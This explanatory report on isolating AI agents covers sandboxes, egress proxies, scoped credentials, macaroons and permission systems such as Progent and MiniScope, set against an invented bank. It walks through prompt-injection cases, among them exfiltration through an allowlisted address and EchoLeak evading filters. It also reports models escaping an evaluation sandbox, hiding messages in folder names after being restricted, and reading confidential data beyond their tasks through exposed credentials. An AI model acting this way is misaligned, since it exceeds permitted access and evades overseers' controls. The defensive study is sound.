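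A container gives the program its own view of the file system and of what else is running. The retail folder doesn't appear in that view unless somebody puts it there. Containers normally share the host's kernel, though some use gVisor, which handles most of the program's kernel requests itself so that fewer reach the host.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host computer. If the program gains full administrator rights, they apply only inside the virtual machine, and it would need to exploit another flaw, for instance in the hypervisor, to reach the host.

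To add up leave days, an agent in a virtual machine needs the folder with the spreadsheet. Somebody has to mount that folder, which means making it visible inside the machine. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can mount a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. Read-only access is enough for the leave calculation. Even without permission to delete, a program that can write to a file can usually ruin it. The mounting software must also follow every link to its final location before checking whether access is allowed, or a link in an approved folder could lead out of it.

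Network segmentation blocks connections between workloads inside the organisation. If the bank puts each silo's agents on a separate segment, a compromised staff agent cannot connect to the retail database server, even with a stolen password. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend separate domains for high-risk agents. They also advise against giving agents write access to logs, because a failing agent could use it to erase the evidence.

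Egress control limits an agent's connections to the outside. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, checks each destination against an allowlist of approved addresses. The staff agent's list needs the model company's address and perhaps little else, so the proxy blocks the message to the stranger. Without egress control, the other layers protect confidentiality much less. OpenAI warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted outbound access can bypass higher-level controls.

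The layers still let the program return a wrong total, or ruin the spreadsheet if the officer mounted it with write access.

### Anthropic's three designs

Willison (2026), a software developer, complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. One exception he praises is Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own products, which covers three designs.

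| | Temporary container | Sandbox with human approval | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What the code can reach | Files in the current session | Writes inside the workspace, reads more widely, no network by default | Folders that the user mounts, approved network addresses |
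| Main cost | No lasting workspace, no access to the user's own files | The user must understand commands | A full virtual machine must start |

The container can reach the least on the user's side, and it mainly protects Anthropic's own systems and keeps customers apart. The bank's officer would have to upload the staff spreadsheet, so the file would leave the bank before any confinement began. The table does not show this drawback.

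Claude Code originally had no sandbox. It could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote anything, ran a command or used the network. Permission requests fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often while it works.

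This design has a weak point, because a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the rules. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can cause a command to run outside the sandbox.

Most Cowork users are not programmers, and Anthropic did not think they could judge whether a command was safe. Cowork's first version therefore ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, and nothing outside it had the authority to grant an exception. This was secure, but Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop out and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out local connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, because some of them have to communicate with programs on the host. The virtual machine therefore confines the code that Claude writes but not the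 connectors, and an administrator has to decide which connectors to allow.

The bank's personnel officer is more like a Cowork user than a programmer, so asking the officer to approve each command would do little to protect the bank. A virtual machine with one read-only folder would suit the leave calculation better, although it makes the agent harder for the bank's security software to monitor.

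### A leak through an approved address

Cowork must contact Anthropic's own service, so that address was on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a credential for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account, which was at the same approved address. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the allowlist, and Anthropic's engineers wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

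The virtual machine confined Claude to the mounted folder, as intended. The boundary that failed was the outbound proxy, which checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. The engineers had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe places. They now think of each entry as a grant of every function that the address offers. The difference is easy to see when the two rules are next to each other:

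```
address rule:     allow if  address is on the list
capability rule:  allow if  (address, account, function) is on the list
```

Suppose the bank approves four addresses that each offer 25 functions. Under the first rule, it has approved all 100 functions for every account that anyone can open at those addresses. A file-sharing service is an obvious risk, but so is any service that stores text or forwards messages. OpenAI similarly tells companies to treat each new tool integration as a grant of capabilities that they need to define and limit.

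Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's credential. It also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material themselves. The check has to happen on the user's computer because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's software.

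A proxy inside the virtual machine probably would not remain effective if an agent gained full control of the machine. Only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would, because they operate outside the machine's kernel.

In Lampson's terms, the leak used a legitimate channel, like the bill. With the repair, the bank can make sure that the staff agent's traffic reaches only the bank's account, but that traffic may still contain any staff record the agent has read. Lampson also wanted the customer to determine what is sent, which is hardly possible when an agent composes its own messages to the model.

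### Did the standard components hold?

Anthropic concludes that standard isolation software held in every deployment it describes, while the parts it had built itself failed. This is plausible, because hypervisors and gVisor have withstood years of attacks. Three other cases, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, fit the pattern. In each, a flaw in Claude Code's own start-up sequence let code from a project folder run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it reads the folder's settings.

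In the approved-address leak, the custom proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad. A well-tested commercial proxy with the same allowlist would have let the same files through, so the leak is weaker evidence against custom proxies than it seems.

Two months later, a standard component did fail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models had escaped from a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking abilities and had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The environment had no direct internet access. Its only permitted network path led to Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog that supplies software packages from an internal store. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out.

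The permitted network path mattered more than the barriers around it. According to OpenAI's later technical report, two agents also gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent got out through Artifactory, which those controls treated as trusted.

Artifactory had also become a storage channel of the kind Lampson described. From May, agents in separate containers left notes for one another there, using a login OpenAI had given them all for downloading packages. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads and restricted requests in early July. Within days, agents were putting messages in folder names. Lampson had warned that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

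The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to customers' models, and the task was to find and exploit weaknesses. An internal research model did most of the damage. A bank's leave calculator would not be given such a task, but the incident shows that a capable model can find new flaws in widely used software. A long record of withstanding human attackers is therefore weaker evidence than it was that software is secure.

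A third kind of failure involves no broken component. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither company noticed until July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved.

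A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its review of recent internal tests partly supports the original claim. The review found no case where a model broke through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, but it found configuration mistakes that models had used. None of those mistakes led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

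A component's age therefore seems a poorer guide to its risk than what it has to let through. A hypervisor exposes a fairly narrow set of functions to the program inside it. A package store or an outbound proxy exists to pass things across the boundary, and an attacker can try to misuse each thing it passes.

Both companies have responded by adding independent layers of protection. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set across the cluster. It is also restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It asks partners who test its models for hacking ability to check the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

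### Separating applications that share a model

A virtual machine around an agent doesn't separate the tools inside it from each other. If the agent can read email and open a document store, text from both ends up in the same context, and an instruction hidden in an email can affect what the agent does with the documents.

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built *IsolateGPT*, a system that gives each application its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central program, the hub, connects the applications when a task needs more than one, such as emailing a colleague a report from a cloud drive.

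1. The hub reads the request and starts the email application in its own compartment.
2. The email application's model finds that it needs a file and asks the hub for help.
3. The hub identifies the cloud drive as the right application and asks the user for permission.
4. The hub passes on the request in a fixed format, and the drive application checks the format before acting.
5. The file returns through the hub, again with the user's consent.

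In a system without these compartments, a malicious email made the assistant steal documents from the drive and then delete the emails that would have revealed the theft. IsolateGPT stopped this because the email application could not reach the drive without the user's consent.

The design also prevents accidental leaks. In another test, a user gave a medical application details of recent heart surgery and later asked for a flight. The travel application requested any personal information already on record, and the ordinary system passed it the medical details. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission before sharing them. When the user refused, the travel application had to request the missing details, which Wu and colleagues consider a necessary loss of convenience.

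The IsolateGPT paper also tested 1,598 attacks on both systems, using OpenAI's GPT-4. Against the ordinary system, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, which always carried a warning, and these attacks succeeded only if the user approved the request. If people approved them at the 93% rate of Claude Code's users, about 7% of the attacks would succeed, roughly a third of the original rate. The warnings would presumably make people more careful, but the experiment did not measure this.

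Isolation didn't reduce the number of correct answers in tests that involved applications. Requests took longer with isolation, especially when they needed several applications.

| Type of request | Ordinary system | IsolateGPT | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No application | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
| One application | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
| Several applications | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |
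| Applications that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |

IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time taken for about three-quarters of the requests. On a sample of one request in ten, it cost 1.85 times as much to run. Current models are much faster than the GPT-4 of 2024, so these proportions are more informative than the times in seconds, though they could be higher or lower in a working system. Wu and colleagues started every compartment from scratch, which a working system would not need to do, but they also granted permissions automatically, so the times leave out any wait for a person to answer.

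The bank's staff agent mostly consults one database, so this kind of separation would slow it only a little. An assistant that combined email, calendars and personnel files might take twice as long, and its users would have to approve each exchange between those sources or give standing permission for some.

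## Credentials and authority borrowed from users

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but the agent still needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, to get into the systems it is meant to use. Whoever sets up the agent chooses whose credential it uses. At the invented bank, that choice can raise the number of records a failure can affect from 3,000 to more than two million.

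### Whose access the agent uses

An agent can act with the rights of the person using it, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does. Suppose the bank's personnel officer looks after one region and may open 3,000 of the 30,000 staff records. An agent working for her can open the same 3,000. But the agent's reach changes with its user. If a fraud investigator with clearance for staff and retail data asks the same agent about leave, a failure can reach 2,030,000 records, the investigator's mailbox and anything else the investigator can open.

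Many companies instead use a service account, a login that belongs to a program, and let several programs share it to save work. If the bank's three agents share one, the account needs access to all three databases, so each agent has access to all three. The silos can merge without anyone deciding to merge them, because an administrator who adds a permission for the advisory agent also gives it to the retail and staff agents. The access log may not reveal the problem, because it shows the same account name whichever agent acted.

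The third option is to give each agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend this, with separate keys or certificates for each agent and a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key not in the register. The staff agent can then open the 30,000 staff records and nothing else, but it can open all of them for anyone who asks, including an officer who is allowed to see only 3,000. To prevent this, the bank has to check both the agent's rights and the user's, and allow only what both permit.

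| Whose access the staff agent uses | Records in reach when the officer asks | Records in reach when the investigator asks |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | 3,000 | 2,030,000 |
| An account shared by all three agents | 2,080,000 | 2,080,000 |
| The agent's own | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Only what agent and user may both open | 3,000 | 30,000 |

OpenAI keeps the agent's identity separate from the user's, so that the system receiving a request can identify both the agent and the user it is acting for. An agent that runs overnight has no user whose rights could limit it, so its own permissions need to be tighter.

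Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that a wrong permission can do more damage with an agent than with an ordinary service account, because an agent may work across several systems in one task. A payroll program with accidental access to retail records would probably never open them, since nobody wrote code for that, but an agent might if they seemed useful.

### Hardy's compiler

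An agent that can open records its user is not allowed to open is a potential confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) took the idea from an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates program code into a form a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

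A good repair was hard to find. The compiler could have refused to put a customer's output in its own directory, but some customers might have had a legitimate reason to write there. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting for two parties. It had the customer's authority to write the debugging output and Tymshare's to write the statistics, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities.

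The six agencies give a modern example in their guidance of May 2026. An organisation uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own privileges. This lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

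As at Tymshare, the organisation granted a broad permission for convenience, and a request that nobody had anticipated caused the trouble. The agencies advise checking authorisation at each request, since an approval given at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent relies on it.

### Capabilities, and a model that chooses

Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify an object and give the holder permission to use it. Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would have supplied one for the output file. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler, and knowing the file's name would not have helped.

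The bank could do much the same for simple requests. The officer selects employee 4417 on a form, and the harness gives the lookup tool a capability for that one record. If hidden text includes an instruction to fetch employee 4418's record as well, the agent has no capability for it. This works because a person the bank trusts picks the record before the model reads any untrusted text.

Capabilities work less well when the agent has to find the object itself. To list the employees who have saved more than 30 days of leave, the agent needs capabilities for all 3,000 records in the officer's region. If it can also send reminders or correct balances, the model chooses which employees this affects. Hardy's compiler had fixed code for each job, and that code would always have used the right capability. A language model has the officer's request in the same context as everything else it has read,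 so an injected instruction can cause it to use a valid capability for the wrong purpose. Capabilities still limit which objects it can choose from.

Common agent frameworks, the software libraries used to build agents, leave even more to the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All of them let a developer restrict which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the specific values the model supplies. For example, a framework may check that an account number has the right format, but not whose account it is. ("Capability" in the paper's title refers to tools, not to Hardy's references.)

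In a demonstration with an invented merchant, a manipulated model asked to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then put a program called ScopeGate between the model and the tool. It checked the account against a list the operator had written in advance and blocked the request. The list must not come from a model at any stage, because an injection that can change the request could change the list too.

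ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that was given the reason for each refusal. The tests exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which accepted a payment amount that was not a number because checking whether such a value exceeds the limit returns false. The evidence that ScopeGate does not interfere with legitimate work is thin, since it comes from only ten harmless requests.

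The same paper reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised action when the attacker presented it as a necessary part of the user's task. Cheaper models that a company might use for high-volume work did so in 60.3% of trials on average, and flagship models in 18.9%. A bank that picks a cheap model for routine questions therefore has more reason to check each call.

A fixed list works for a merchant that knows its own account number, but it doesn't help when the correct value is new, such as the unverified bank details on a supplier's first invoice.

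### The life of a task token

Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, observes that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at set-up, covering every task its role might involve. A task-scoped token covers one piece of work. OpenAI describes how to issue such a token and exchange it for narrower credentials, and at the bank this might go as follows:

1. The officer signs in and asks how much leave employee 4417 has left. The bank's token service issues a task token tied to the officer, the staff agent and this purpose.
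2. The harness shows the task token to the token service and asks for a credential for the staff database.
3. The service checks that the task needs this access and that both the officer and the agent may have it. It then issues a credential that is narrower than the task token.
4. The harness sends the query with the new credential. The database checks that the credential is genuine, current and meant for this database, and that it covers the query.
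5. The database credential expires after a minute. The task token expires when the task ends.

```
task token            user: personnel officer    agent: staff agent
                      purpose: leave question    expires: 10 minutes

database credential   valid at: staff database   action: read leave_days
                      employee: 4417             expires: 1 minute
```

The harness or a separate credential manager holds both credentials, so the model never sees them and cannot repeat them in an answer. If hidden text in a document makes the agent request the salary table, the database rejects the request. A failure during this task can reach only one number in one record. Under OpenAI's approach, an agent that needs more access would pause and ask for a new grant.

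*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) replayed the same out-of-scope requests from compromised agents with different credentials. Broad credentials let 1,649 of these requests through, while three scoped arrangements let none through. This is expected, because a scoped credential that works must block anything outside its scope. Showing that agents remain useful is harder, and in a separate trial on AgentDojo they completed few tasks.

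A narrow token also works only if the receiving service supports its limits. Most web services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without their password. An OAuth permission, called a scope, normally covers a type of action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent make transfers but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob. A proposed extension lets a permission include such details, but each new transfer then needs its own permission, which may mean asking the user every time.

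Limits can also get lost when software turns a policy into a credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records that limit correctly but issues a general permission to send mail. The mail service would correctly accept this credential even if the agent sent the summary to Bob. If the bank's database cannot enforce a limit to employee 4417, the bank needs to put that check in the lookup tool and make sure the agent has no other way into the database.

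Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. A standard called DPoP ties the token to a secret key held by the software that requested it. Each request must include a new proof made with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. DPoP doesn't limit what the rightful holder can do with the token.

### Passing authority to other agents

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. If an agent passes on its token, every helper gets the same access. A macaroon, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets any holder add restrictions but not remove them.

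Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which takes a key and a piece of text and produces a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work out the key from the code. Suppose the staff database has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for one region's staff records. The staff agent then delegates the lookup of a single employee to a helper.

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  token number)
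s1 = HMAC(s0, "northern region only")      held by the staff agent
s2 = HMAC(s1, "employee 4417 only")        passed to the helper
```

The staff agent adds the restriction to employee 4417 and uses s1 as the key to compute s2. It gives the helper the token number, both restrictions and s2, but keeps s1. It can do this without contacting the database. The helper could add a third restriction, such as an expiry time, in the same way. It cannot remove the restriction to employee 4417, because it would need s1, which it cannot work out from s2. When the helper makes a request, the database starts from K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s2. It then checks that the request meets every restriction.

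The mathematics guarantees that a helper's token grants no more authority than its parent's, but the parent still decides how much to pass on within that limit. If the parent is a language model, an injection can cause it to pass on everything it has. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the model has seen any project files or tool output. Helpers can receive authority only within that ceiling. The model still proposes each helper's share, so hostile text could affect how the agent divides the authority but not the total.

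Individual limits can also add up to more than anyone intended. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item asks two helpers to buy it and gives each a limit of one. Both stay within their limits and the user gets two. A retry after a timeout can have the same effect if the original order went through. A macaroon cannot prevent this on its own, because neither token contains a record of the other. The helpers need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it. Checking and reserving must happen in a single step so that only one helper can claim the item.

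The six agencies want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. They also advise against letting agents change their own privileges.

### Working out what a task needs

Writing a policy for every possible request would take far too long, so researchers have tried to automate it. An agent often discovers halfway through a task that it needs another tool, so their systems need to allow for this.

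*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls and argument values. Ordinary software then checks every call against the list. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email says. The first list allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but nothing on the list allows this.

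Each proposed policy change goes to a solver, a program that can prove whether the new policy permits anything the old one did not. A change that permits nothing new takes effect at once, while any other change needs approval from a person or an automatic rule. A manipulated model therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

Shi and colleagues ran both the agent and the policy writer on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded at the following rates:

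| Arrangement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates allowed, every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

The agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, whereas Girrens and Wang found a steep fall with their integrity checks. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

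The 1.0% figure comes from a set-up in which nobody refused to widen the agent's permissions, so the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval contributed little to it. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything hostile. This is encouraging for the bank because many of its requests, such as a question about leave, are clear from the start. Only 6% of updates needed approval, but these may be the hard ones. Alice's instructions and the attacker's both arrived by email, and the approver has to tell them apart.

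*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because a malicious tool result could loosen the policy during an update. The solver check addresses this if someone reviews the changes. Another criticism, that Progent controls tool calls but not the text of the agent's answers, still applies.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes its permissions from the OAuth scopes that services already have. It ranks the scopes by how many tools each one gives access to, so permission to read email ranks below permission to read, send and delete it. The agent submits a plan, and an optimisation program finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers it. MiniScope starts with no permissions and asks the user for new ones, much as a phone asks before letting an app use the camera. It keeps the user's credentials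 away from the agent.

Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added 1 to 7% to the running time. When the researchers asked language models to choose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set in 70 to 83% of cases and openly available models in 20 to 34%. MiniScope also identified six real connectors that had more access than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, people might well start approving requests without reading them, as Anthropic feared with Claude Code.

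MiniScope can be no more precise than the scopes. Once the user has allowed the agent to delete email, MiniScope won't stop it from deleting the wrong message. MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. Zhou and Zhang point out that a plan may need every permission requested for it and still be needlessly intrusive. The staff agent could answer the leave question by downloading the region's records or by calling the lookup tool for one employee. The smallest set of permissions for the download is much larger than for the lookup.

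A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where either of two sets would be enough and neither contains the other. For example, the staff agent might find out who is away today from either leave records or calendars. Choosing between them requires judging which is more sensitive, and MiniScope uses its cost formula for that.

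Progent and MiniScope are difficult to compare because Progent's main results concern attacks and MiniScope's concern excess permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems. It recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

### Access that nobody meant to give

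These methods control access that an organisation grants to an agent. An agent or an attacker can also use exposed access, meaning a working credential that somebody left within reach. PocketOS lost its database this way after its coding agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Suppose the bank's staff agent has a task token for one record, and a shared folder contains a forgotten password for the retail database. If the agent can read the folder and connect to that database, a failure can reach 2,000,001 records. The token service cannot prevent this, because an agent with the password doesn't need a token to open the database.

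In the Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025, attackers stole access that companies had granted to a supplier. Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, talks to potential customers on companies' websites. Many companies had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those accounts. Attackers got into Salesloft's code repository and then into Drift's cloud environment, where they took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to export data from the companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

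The attackers presented valid tokens, so Salesforce responded as it would have to Drift. The chat agent did not misbehave, and the attackers did not have to break into each customer's systems. Salesforce still kept customers separate from one another, but Drift held its customers' tokens in one place. Narrower token scopes would have reduced what the attackers could export. Tying the tokens to a secret key might also have helped, unless Drift kept the key in the same environment.

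The attackers then searched the exported data for more credentials, such as cloud access keys and passwords that people had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 access tokens for its own services in the stolen data and replaced them. Access that customers had granted to a chat agent thus led the attackers to credentials for other systems.

In October 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, reported that AI agents had used exposed access to enter live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. Several AI model providers had disclosed this behaviour by their own models, according to advisory CIAD-2026-0049 in CERT-In's *Advisories*. The models went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in through credentials and connection settings in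 application configuration and public code repositories, and through permissive cloud roles. None of the organisations noticed the access, and they learned of it only because the providers reviewed their own records and reported it.

A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program can take on without its own password. A permissive role falls between granted and exposed access, because an administrator created it and the cloud service correctly allows whatever it covers, but nobody intended an outside agent to use it. Removing passwords from files doesn't fix this, so the administrator has to narrow the role.

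CERT-In also found that agents in separate operations worked out and reused the same exposed credential. Wiping an agent's context between tasks therefore offers little protection, because the next run can find the credential again.

These agents belonged to outside companies, so the Indian organisations could not have limited them with their own task tokens or policies, but they could have removed the credentials. According to the advisory, the underlying weaknesses were conventional. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) lists among them keys in source code, configuration files and the histories of public repositories. A key deleted from the current version of a file remains in the repository's history, and anyone who has copied it can use it until the service that accepts it cancels it.

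## Harm done with permitted access

An organisation can delete forgotten passwords and narrow its cloud roles, but it cannot remove the access an agent needs for its work, and that access alone is enough for the agent to leak or destroy data.

### Why the rules allow the leak

Suppose an employee of the invented bank applies for a job elsewhere, and the new employer asks for a reference. A personnel officer has the staff agent write it. The bank's references describe how well people worked, so the agent has to read the employee's performance reviews, one of which mentions a long illness. The illness doesn't belong in the letter, but the access rules will not keep it out:

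1. The task requires the agent to read the employee's file (A) and send a letter to the new employer (B).
2. An access rule judges each operation separately. It checks who wants to read what, or who wants to send something where, but not where the content of a message came from.
3. Any set of rules that permits the task must therefore allow both the read and the send.
4. With both allowed, the agent can send B anything that A contains.

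```
the task needs      read(agent, A)   -> allow
                    send(agent, B)   -> allow

so the rules allow  x = read(agent, A)
                    send(agent, B, x)      for any x in A
```

The conclusion is only about what the rules prevent. A good model would nearly always leave out the illness, but the bank would then be relying on the model's judgement, which it built partitions to avoid.

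The argument matters more when the agent reads much more than it should send. When an officer asks about leave, a task token can limit the agent to the one number that answers the question, so there is almost nothing else to leak. The bank can't shrink A this way when the agent writes a reference, because the praise and the illness may be in the same paragraph of a review. Someone could first prepare a copy of the reviews without the private details, but that is most of the work the bank wanted the agent to do.

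The second premise is true of ordinary logins, sandboxes and tokens, but not of every possible rule. Bell-LaPadula treats anything the staff agent writes as if it may contain staff data, so it would block the letter to an outsider, preventing both the leak and the reference. If the bank exempts references from the rule, they can disclose the illness. Information-flow control is meant to be more selective by tracking the data itself.

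An AI agent can leak secrets without an attacker. In *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's variables instead and exposed live passwords.

### Narrower recipients, human approval and content filters

The bank could limit the agent to one address for this task, that of the new employer's personnel department. This would keep the file from strangers, but not from the new employer, which is the party that should not learn about the illness. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests for this kind of mistake in a simulated company, where a customer's account may contain an internal risk score that the agent may pass on to that customer. A list of approved recipients would not prevent the mistake,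 because the information goes to the right recipient.

Human approval suits the reference letter better, because the letter is short and the officer knows what to leave out. The 93% approval rate among Claude Code's users suggests that it works less well for an agent that sends hundreds of messages a day. OpenAI advises showing the approver the proposed effect, the data affected and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

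Approval of the final action also comes too late to stop an improper read. *DeputyBench* (2026), a test of whether company agents respect conditions on access, gives the example of an agent that pays suppliers. Before paying, the agent should check that the supplier has passed verification, and only then open the supplier's confidential record. One agent checks first, finds that verification failed and stops. Another opens the record, then discovers the failed verification and refuses to pay. Someone who reviews only payments would see no difference between them. If the second agent used an external model, it would also have sent the record to the model company.

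The bank could also scan outgoing messages for confidential content. A filter can work well for information in a fixed format, such as account numbers, but it has more trouble with a sentence such as "She was away for most of the spring", which hints at the illness without using a medical word. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would need only 14 attempts for a better than even chance of success. But accidental leaks don't involve an attacker who keeps trying, so a filter that caught 95% of them would be well worth having.

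### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Private data and outside communication correspond to the read and the send in the argument above. Untrusted content lets an outsider choose what the agent sends, because language models follow instructions in the text they receive and cannot reliably identify who wrote them.

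The staff agent has all three if it reads the new employer's email itself. The email could contain hidden text asking for the employee's salary and medical history. If the officer reads the email and gives the agent only a name and an address, the attacker's text can't reach the agent, although the agent can still make a mistake.

Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products since April 2023. The makers promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the way data got out. They cannot do this for customers who combine tools from several companies, so he advises those customers to avoid bringing the three ingredients together. This is hard because one tool can supply all three. A connector for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, could read public problem reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes. An agent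 can even send data out by loading an image from a web address that contains the data.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns that retrieval, summarising and external communication can combine to cause unintended leaks. OpenAI recommends testing tools both individually and in combination, and reviewing them again after updates, because an update may let a read-only connector send data. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, so it is probably more practical to record which of Willison's three ingredients each tool supplies and look closely at any agent that has all three.

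EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was a case of the trifecta in a product that already had access controls. The research firm Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing malicious instructions. If Copilot picked up the email while gathering material for an answer, the instructions could make it send private data from its context to the attacker.

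In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of a familiar attack, in which the assistant puts private data into a link and the attacker receives it when somebody clicks. EchoLeak did not need anyone to click. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack evaded two content filters: Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a safeguard that removes links.

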